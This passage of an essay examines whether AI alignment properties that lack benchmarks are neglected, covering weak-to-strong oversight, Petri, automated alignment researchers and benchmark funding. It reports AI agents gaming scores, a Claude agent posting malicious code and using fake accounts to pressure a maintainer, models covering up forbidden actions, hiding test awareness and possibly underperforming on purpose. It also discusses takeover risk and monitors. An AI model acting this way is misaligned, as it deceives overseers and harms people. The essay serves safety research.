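In the comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that a world halfway to this kind of failure would be unstable. If people had fairly well aligned AI, they would use it to build better aligned AI and to fix problems such as feeds that maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to fix such problems, they would soon lose almost all control. In the first case, neglect would correct itself, because AI would help with the properties that people had found too hard. But people would have to recognise good help, which is difficult for properties they can't score. Another commenter,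 Wei Dai, worried that one vivid story would make readers forget the many other ways in which AI could go badly.

Christiano replied in 2019 that he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He has since become much more pessimistic. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in Toronto in November 2026 he put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the lectures, which is that training rewards a model for a high score rather than for helping people, and that more capable models are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave the example of the British cybersecurity test mentioned earlier, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code and used fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer.

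That incident is good evidence that a capable model may pursue an assigned goal by means its developer would never approve. It is much weaker evidence of neglect, because evaluators found the behaviour and investigated it. The estimate of a 50% chance is also one expert's judgement, not a calculation others could check.

In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the same month (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that better graders, and ways to stop models from earning reward without doing the task, will help for the next few generations of models. He does not think that any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. On this view, work on scores is worth doing but will stop being enough before the hardest part of the problem arrives. The remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves,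 which is close to what Shulman suggested in 2019.

### Wentworth on choosing easy problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, writes that most safety researchers work on easy problems and neglect those that could decide whether humanity survives.

He explains this mainly by selection. In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a person judges between them. He produces some small results that anyone can see, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him, although nobody can easily measure how much his work matters.

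Selection like this can change a field quickly. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and after a year 10% of those working on the hard problem and 60% of those working on the easy one have results. If funders renew only the grants of people with results, 5 researchers remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easy one. The easy problem's share of researchers has risen from 50% to 86%, although nobody has changed their mind about which problem is more important.

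Wentworth adds two other mechanisms. A researcher who sees no way to start on the hardest part of a problem may work on something easier and justify the choice afterwards. And the head of an AI company has an obvious reason to prefer a theory of alignment that doesn't imply the company should stop racing its rivals.

The selection mechanism is plausible, and its effect resembles the crowding in the streetlight experiment. But Wentworth assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems. He says the post is not meant to convince people who disagree, and refers them to other essays for the arguments. He also concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones.

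In a critical review published with Wentworth's post, the reviewer argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers rightly prioritising tractable problems. The reviewer thinks that s, from the earlier example, is very low for Wentworth's preferred problems. The reviewer also says that Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of people in one training programme, and that most work in many fields is poor, which doesn't make those fields failures. A more favourable reviewer praises his account of how researchers turn away from hard problems, but doubts that they must attack the central problem directly, since people with good research taste can also make progress by following their curiosity.

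The two sides disagree about which problems are hard. Chen, Wen and Kirchner give scalable oversight as an example of a problem that is hard to supervise, but Wentworth uses debate, one of the main proposals for scalable oversight, as his example of the easy choice. He objects to work that produces results without addressing the real difficulty. Benchmarks are one way to produce such results, but a theorem about a toy model or a successful small experiment could also keep a researcher funded. If Wentworth is right, a field with no safety benchmarks could still neglect its hardest problems.

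### Lotfi and colleagues on missing ground truth

In their position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks worked for capabilities because the right answers existed independently of the people doing the scoring. For example, a photograph either contains a bird or it doesn't, and the rules of Go are fixed before a game begins. The paper argues that whether a system is aligned, interpretable or safe depends instead on standards that people have to work out together and may later revise.

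One of their examples is fairness. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose a program predicts who will commit another crime in two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people reoffend, and in the second 20 do. In both groups, the program flags 80% of those who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend. By those two standards, it treats the groups equally. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, it can't meet all three standards at once. Someone therefore has to decide which standard matters most before anyone can write the benchmark.

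Lotfi and colleagues argue that if researchers adopt a benchmark before settling such questions, the field will make progress towards whichever definition caught on first, and may lose ideas whose value nobody can see yet. They compare such ideas to exaptations, traits that evolved for one purpose and later served another, as when jaw bones became part of the middle ear. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn, appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors that did not mention neural networks. Nobody could have set a benchmark for it, because nobody knew the field would need it.

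This argument is persuasive for fairness and for many social effects, where people disagree about what a good outcome would be. It is less persuasive for honesty, because whether a model knew that its answer was false is a question of fact, though the fact may be hidden inside the model. Nearly everyone would also agree that the agent in the British test should not have invented fake accounts. For properties like these, the difficulty is getting the evidence, and better measurement tools could solve that without public deliberation. Some capability benchmarks also lack an independent right answer, such as those in which experts judge office work.

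The first of five objections that Lotfi and colleagues answer is that benchmarks have produced enormous success. They reply that success with capabilities is not evidence about alignment. The second is that nobody can observe the ideas a field has lost, so the loss they describe can't be disproved. They concede this but compare it to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which ones will turn out to be essential. The comparison is a good argument for some variety in research, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to give up for that variety or show that benchmarks caused the loss. Lotfi and colleagues accept that computing costs and the structure of the industry also narrow research.

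Another objection is that protected funding would shelter bad work. They accept that some of it would fail, and propose time-limited support followed by a review. They also consider the view that rich AI companies already do exploratory work. They reply that this leaves the choice of questions to a few organisations, which may undersupply research that mostly benefits the public.

The last objection is that alignment needs more measurement, since RLHF succeeded because people could evaluate it. Lotfi and colleagues agree that researchers should develop metrics for alignment. They object only to making those metrics the main test of good research before anyone has shown that they track the real goal. This position leaves open how neglected hard-to-measure properties are now. Their historical examples are all ideas that survived long periods out of fashion, so they can't show how often good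 ideas disappear.

### Large investments without a leaderboard

Interpretability is the main counterexample to the view that companies won't fund research that has no benchmark score. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that the company and the wider field spent several years trying to develop something like a highly precise scan of the inside of AI models. Google DeepMind also has an interpretability team. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed an acquisition or partnership with the interpretability startup Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work of one of its researchers.

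Some of this research addresses honesty in cases that outsiders can't check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes two language models trained to work as a pair. The first describes another model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, in ordinary language. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description, and the pair earns more reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

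Even here, the researchers optimised a proxy. They trained for accurate reconstruction, which is measurable but does not guarantee that a description is true, and the training does not directly reward truthful explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. They also tested the tool on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it. Interpretability attracted money before it had tests like this, but researchers are now developing them.

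Companies have also paid for work on written constitutions, which set out how a model should behave and why. Carlsmith, who had spent years researching risks from advanced AI, announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and constitution. There is no obvious way to score the quality of a constitution, but Anthropic can test some of its effects, as Kutasov and colleagues did with their fictional dilemmas.

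Research on overseeing stronger models usually relies on a stand-in for the real problem. Anthropic's August 2026 post describes an earlier experiment in which automated researchers looked for ways to use a weak AI model to teach a stronger one. This setup is useful because people are still more capable than the weak teacher and can check what the student learned. But it can't fully reproduce a situation in which the student is more capable than everyone who might check it.

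So the absence of a leaderboard doesn't stop investment. But a large investment could still be too small, and all this work comes from companies whose leaders or staff already cared about the problems. Interpretability and constitutions also help companies build products, since a developer that understands its model or can describe the character it wants can more easily fix the problems customers complain about.

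### Why two interpretability teams changed course

Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since moved away from the most ambitious form of interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to more direct work on problems that matter for safety, and would judge its progress by empirical feedback. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes the new approach as based on proxy tasks that the team can test on today's models.

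Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its long-term aim had been to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team had come to favour research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

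Lindsey gives several reasons. One is that people may soon learn less about a model by reading its answers and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what the models were "thinking" at the time. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text was working well enough to support monitors that Anthropic already uses, though not well enough for the company to rely on them as its main defence.

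These decisions are mixed evidence for neglect. Two leading teams gave up a goal with no clear measure of success for work that would be useful sooner, and the Google DeepMind team's emphasis on testable proxy tasks suggests that measurability mattered. Lindsey's stated reasons fit that explanation less well, because they concern urgency and what had turned out to be feasible. The new work also includes monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words, which is one of the hardest properties to score. In this case, a shorter time horizon moved effort towards a hard-to-measure property.

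Focusing on short-term research can also be sensible. If Christiano is right that rapid development carries an even chance of a takeover within three years, research that takes longer than that to produce results has an even chance of arriving too late. Someone who expects progress to take decades should value long-term work more. The estimate of how much time is left justifies the choice between short-term and long-term work more than the availability of a benchmark does.

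Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neglecting unscored properties would do little harm if progress on scored ones spread to them. The automated researchers' best methods did carry over to unfamiliar benchmarks and larger models, but those tests measured the same failures the researchers had been trying to fix. They don't show that a method for reducing sycophancy also makes a model more willing to accept correction. If progress on one property often fails to spread to others, someone has to work on the unscored properties directly.

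### Difficulty, money and people

Hard-to-measure alignment properties may lag partly because the problems they concern may not fully exist yet, and a benchmark would not change that. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) writes that most current language models are pretty well aligned but that he is very worried about future ones. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman. Hubinger agrees in the same article that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Researchers can build stand-ins for that situation, but they cannot test a system that nobody has built, even with unlimited funding.

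A lack of commercial reward is another possible cause. A customer who receives a false answer may complain or leave, which gives a developer some reason to work on honesty. But no particular customer is buying good behaviour among thousands of agents from different companies, and a developer whose model slowly damages public debate bears only a small part of the harm. If money is the main cause, properties like these should get little attention even where tests exist. There is some evidence for this in work on bias, where many benchmarks exist but Desai and colleagues found only one of them in two major model releases.

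The field may also have too few people. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, argued that far fewer people worked on alignment than outsiders imagined. Wentworth thinks the shortage is mainly one of skill, and would recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics PhD graduate. A general shortage of researchers would hold back every alignment property, including those with benchmarks, so it can't by itself explain why some lag behind others. A shortage of people with a rare skill could explain the lag if they are the only ones who can make progress on the hardest problems.

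The causes can also reinforce one another. A property with no score is harder to study, which discourages new researchers, and a company can't easily advertise an improvement it can't demonstrate. A benchmark would help with both problems, but it would not create a customer or provide a superhuman system to test. Among the five properties, the case for neglect seems strongest for the behaviour of many agents together and for slow social effects, because they lack both a score and a company with a strong interest in paying for the work. The case is weaker for honesty when no one can check, because several well-funded interpretability teams are now looking for ways to observe it.

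## Can benchmarks be built to steer research toward safety?

If some safety properties advance slowly because nobody can measure them, one response is to build benchmarks for them. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside argued for this in 2022. In their view, machine learning advances when researchers have a clear metric and keep the methods that improve it. They concluded that anyone who wants these researchers to work on safety should give them a safety metric, preferably an automatic one, because human grading is slow, expensive and noisy.

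The metric doesn't have to cover the whole problem. Hendrycks and Woodside recommended looking for "microcosms" of larger safety problems, much as an engineer who wants a faster racing bicycle can first test its shape in a wind tunnel. They also argued that datasets outlast methods. Someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that people still use, but could have built a dataset that lasted. A year earlier, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, had listed four problems that they considered ready for research: withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering AI systems, and reducing the hazards of deployment.

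Supplying a metric does not reliably produce progress. About half the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues studied attracted almost no users, and leading companies largely ignored ARC-AGI for about five years. Hendrycks and Woodside chose ImageNet as their main example of a good microcosm, arguing that accuracy on it predicts success elsewhere. But Fang and colleagues found that, among the better networks, ImageNet accuracy barely predicted success on practical tasks such as grading eye disease. A safety benchmark needs both researchers who use it and evidence that gains on it carry over to other tasks.

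### The SafeBench prizes

In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench, a Schmidt Sciences-funded competition for new safety benchmarks. It attracted nearly 100 entries. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy the measurement was. Eight winners shared $250,000. The Center's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* announced the results and describes the winners.

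| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether models can solve 40 professional-level hacking challenges |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How well attackers can plant hidden triggers in a model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications |
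| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether jailbreaks written for text models also work on models that read images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether a tester can spot a deceptive model from its internal activity |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What models know about themselves and their situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether models can find and fix errors in biology lab protocols |

Half of these benchmarks (Cybench, CVE-Bench, BioLP-bench and the Situational Awareness Dataset) measure abilities that could make a model more dangerous. People can use them to spot a risk, but a developer doesn't make its model safer by raising its score on them. Three others concern attacks by outsiders.

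Only Poser directly targets hidden misalignment. It uses 324 pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained to be consistently aligned and the other to be deceptive, so the right answer for each pair is known. Models trained to deceive may differ internally from models that become deceptive on their own, but Poser does try to score a property that most behavioural tests would miss. The judges' preference for easy measurements probably worked against entries of this kind.

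By the time of the awards, the US and UK AI safety institutes and Anthropic had used Cybench to evaluate leading models. The August 2026 experiment with automated alignment researchers, described in the previous section, used none of the eight winners, but it did use three other benchmarks that Hendrycks helped to write: MACHIAVELLI, HarmBench and MASK. Researchers are therefore using his benchmarks as targets for alignment work.

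The number of safety benchmarks has also grown quickly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites a survey in which roughly 46% of the safety benchmarks dated from 2023. ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and drew attention to AI safety, so the growth might have happened without anyone arguing for more safety benchmarks.

### Scoring the oversight of stronger models

Oversight of AI systems more capable than people looks impossible to score, because nobody could reliably mark their answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got around this with a stand-in. A small model plays the human supervisor and a larger model plays the superhuman system. The tasks have known answers, so the researchers can mark the larger model's work even where its supervisor can't. They measure three things:

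1. They train the small model on correct answers and test it. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. The small model answers a new set of questions, making some mistakes, and the researchers train the large model on those answers. The large model's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

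PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. If the large model gets 75% after learning from the supervisor's answers, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

A student model can beat its teacher here because its earlier training already gave it much of the ability the task requires, and the teacher only has to draw that ability out. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded confidence in its own predictions. Results were much worse on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to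 what companies do when they align a model.

The PGR is an average, so it doesn't show which questions the student still gets wrong. In the example, the student fails on a quarter of the questions, and these could include the most dangerous ones. The score is also unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor had scored 78% instead of 60%, a change of one percentage point in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.5.

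The stand-in also differs from the real problem. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be good at imitating people, and so may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could do these tasks, which may have made its knowledge unusually easy to draw out. It also had no evident incentive to mislead its supervisor. A high PGR is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on a model that deliberately conceals its knowledge.

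### Scoring behaviour with Petri

Many kinds of misbehaviour have no list of questions with right answers, so Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has one AI model put another in tempting situations. A person writes a short instruction, for example to give the tested model private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. An "auditor" model then invents the details, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. Anthropic says the auditor can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A "judge" model then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception.

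Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version with 181 of these instructions. Two auditors tried each one on every model and three judges scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall, while Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. The new scenarios include collusion between agents, so there is now a rough score for one of the properties that seem hardest to measure. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute relies on it heavily when testing whether models would sabotage AI research.

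The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Suppose a model lies in half of the scenarios that tempt it to lie. If 20 of the 181 scenarios do so, the model will lie in 5.5% of the 181, and if 40 do, it will lie in 11%. The number of such scenarios is largely arbitrary, as Anthropic acknowledges, so neither figure estimates how often the model would lie to customers. Petri also can't give a reliable score for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to include.

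Another problem is that models can recognise the test. Anthropic rewrote the instructions and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, counting only cases in which the model said it suspected a test. The changes also made some opportunities for misbehaviour so subtle that models missed them and therefore appeared to have resisted them. An add-on to the third version can run tests with the instructions and software the model has in real use.

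### AI systems that do the research

Once a problem has a score, AI systems can work on it too. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chatbot answers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

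The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 partly reflects tuning to the test. Results on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was only half a point, which could easily be chance.

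Agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change a single yes-or-no prediction, resubmit the whole set and see whether the score rose, which reveals the correct answer. On the coding task, where the model was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead.

In the August experiment, Chen and colleagues made the score harder to game. For each safety benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed, as a percentage. They then took the geometric mean of these percentages (the nth root of the product of n values) across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it makes no progress on one of them, its overall score is zero.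 When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the results did not generalise, according to Anthropic's full report.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The comparison with 28 human researchers gave these methods an advantage, because each winning method was the best of roughly 150, while the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The check for lost abilities could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

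In a part of the experiment closer to the situation that worries safety researchers, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the best set of about 2,400 examples had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. These scores came from Petri, so they are weak evidence about failures that Petri can't detect.

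### Does automation help with the rest?

Automated researchers have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark, as Anthropic's August report acknowledges. How much automation speeds up alignment as a whole therefore depends on how much of the work can be scored. Suppose that making a new model safe takes 100 months of work, and that half of it can be scored. If automation makes that half ten times as fast, the total falls only to 55 months, unless the people it frees can speed up the other half.

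Wen and colleagues hope benchmarks can steer research toward safety. They argue that well-specified problems take researchers' time away from vaguer and riskier ones. Anthropic adds that better weak-to-strong methods could be used to train AI systems to judge work that has no clear score, such as a research plan. That would extend automation to unscored work, but only if methods found on scored tasks also work on unscored ones. The mixed results on coding and on Claude Sonnet 4 are a reason to doubt that they will.

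Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating the unscored part could do harm even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. That part includes judging whether good results on today's tests mean that a more capable model will be safe. People often misjudge such questions, and because training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

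Combining evidence from several safety tests is also difficult, because the tests may share errors. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that all three pass it is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but it could be 10%, a hundred times higher, if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Shared assumptions are likely if copies of one AI model design all three tests. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but here people may discover it only after a company has released the dangerous model.

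The cheating in the April experiment supports this warning. Wen and colleagues could check their agents' methods against known answers, but on a task without known answers, similar cheating could pass for a discovery. They conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing good evaluations. METR's results, described earlier, suggest that AI systems are not yet much help with designing them.

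### Tests of dangerous abilities as targets

Benchmarks can also steer research towards the abilities that safety researchers fear. *Model Evaluations for Extreme Risks*, by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, argues that developers need tests for skills such as hacking and manipulation because they can't take precautions against a danger they haven't noticed. But the essay *What's the deal with evals* objects that each new test gives AI companies another score on which to beat their rivals. For example, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified partly to track risk, and companies came to routinely advertise new models with their scores on it.

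A common reply, made in the online discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain*, is that leading companies already have private tests, so a public one would help them very little but would let everyone else see how fast a dangerous ability is improving. The discussion also mentions the argument that a test covering a small part of a field has limited use for training.

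The reply is fairly convincing for the largest companies, which can afford to build their own tests. It is less convincing for smaller developers, and it doesn't account for the publicity that only a public ranking brings. The risk is probably highest for dangerous abilities that also attract customers, such as finding security flaws or automating AI research. Many companies would boast about these, while few would boast that their model can help design a pathogen.

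Testers can keep their questions secret, or they can share them only with governments and chosen evaluators and publish a small sample so that outsiders can judge their quality. Secrecy stops a developer from training on the questions themselves, but not on similar tasks, and it makes errors in the test harder for outsiders to find.

### The FrontierMath dispute

Secrecy also fails if the wrong party has access. A dispute in January 2025 over FrontierMath's funding illustrates the problem, although the benchmark tests mathematics rather than a dangerous ability. OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions from Epoch AI. Epoch AI later clarified that OpenAI owned the questions and could see them and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. A non-disclosure agreement had at first kept Epoch AI from revealing the funding, and OpenAI's o3 had meanwhile set a record on the benchmark.

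The online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it, and *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported the reaction. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu publicly admitted that "we should have pushed harder" for permission to disclose it, particularly to the mathematicians. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and one commenter advised Epoch to get the agreement in writing. The holdout set was also unfinished. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said, as The Decoder reported, that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

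OpenAI said that it had not used the data to guide the development of o3, and the later results on the hardest problems, described earlier, show no sign of memorisation. But a company that promises not to train on a test could still use the questions to choose between versions of a model or between training methods, which would steer development without any question entering the training data. For a test of a dangerous ability, the terms would need to cover this use too and publicly list who can see the questions.

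Independent funding and ownership make such terms easier to insist on. Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. Epoch AI has found other large donors, and its list of funders includes a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. That grant is about 90 times the SafeBench prize money, and Epoch AI mostly measures what AI can do, not how safe it is.

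### Other ways to reward safety research

Lotfi and colleagues propose using several standards at once to weaken the influence of any single score. Suppose a conference has room for two papers and rates each submission from 0 to 10, first for originality and then for benchmark results. Three papers are submitted, with ratings of 9 and 2, 7 and 7, and 6 and 6. If the conference averages the ratings, it will reject the first paper, which is the most original. If it takes the top paper on each standard, it will accept the first and second. Lotfi and colleagues also propose choosing partly at random between papers of nearly equal merit, and treating strong disagreement among reviewers as a possible sign of a new idea.

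Using several standards helps most when they have different weaknesses. In the August experiment, optimising a single safety benchmark was not enough, which supports this on a small scale. Five benchmarks that all rely on the same kind of AI judge would give less protection. If nobody can score a safety property, a paper on it still needs a reviewer who can recognise good work.

Long-term funding that doesn't depend on benchmark scores would help such work survive until someone can evaluate it. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of the LSTM, a type of neural network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Researchers largely moved on to other methods, but LSTMs later powered voice assistants. The example shows the value of patience, but it doesn't help funders tell the next LSTM from a dead end. Such funding is therefore best suited to problems like overseeing superhuman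 systems, where the available scores are known to be poor measures of what researchers care about.

Governments can fund or require better benchmarks. Article 15(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and other ways to measure the accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI systems. Governments can support tests that no company has a commercial reason to build, and they can legally require developers to respond to the results. But accuracy and robustness are among the easier safety properties to score, and requiring the Commission to encourage benchmarks doesn't guarantee that the benchmarks will be good.

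Lotfi and colleagues warn that a flawed standard is much harder to change once it becomes law. If a regulator had adopted the image-robustness standard described earlier, companies could have met it with systems that still failed when someone put a sticker in the scene. A law that names the required property and lets an agency choose the tests would be easier to update.

Legal thresholds can also give developers a reason to aim for low scores instead of high ones. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* predicts that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models the Act treats as posing systemic risks, a category that carries extra duties. A developer close to the threshold could avoid those duties by scoring low, and a model can underperform on purpose. Regulators who rely on such a test would need to check for hidden abilities themselves, for example by training a copy of the model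 on similar tasks before they score it.
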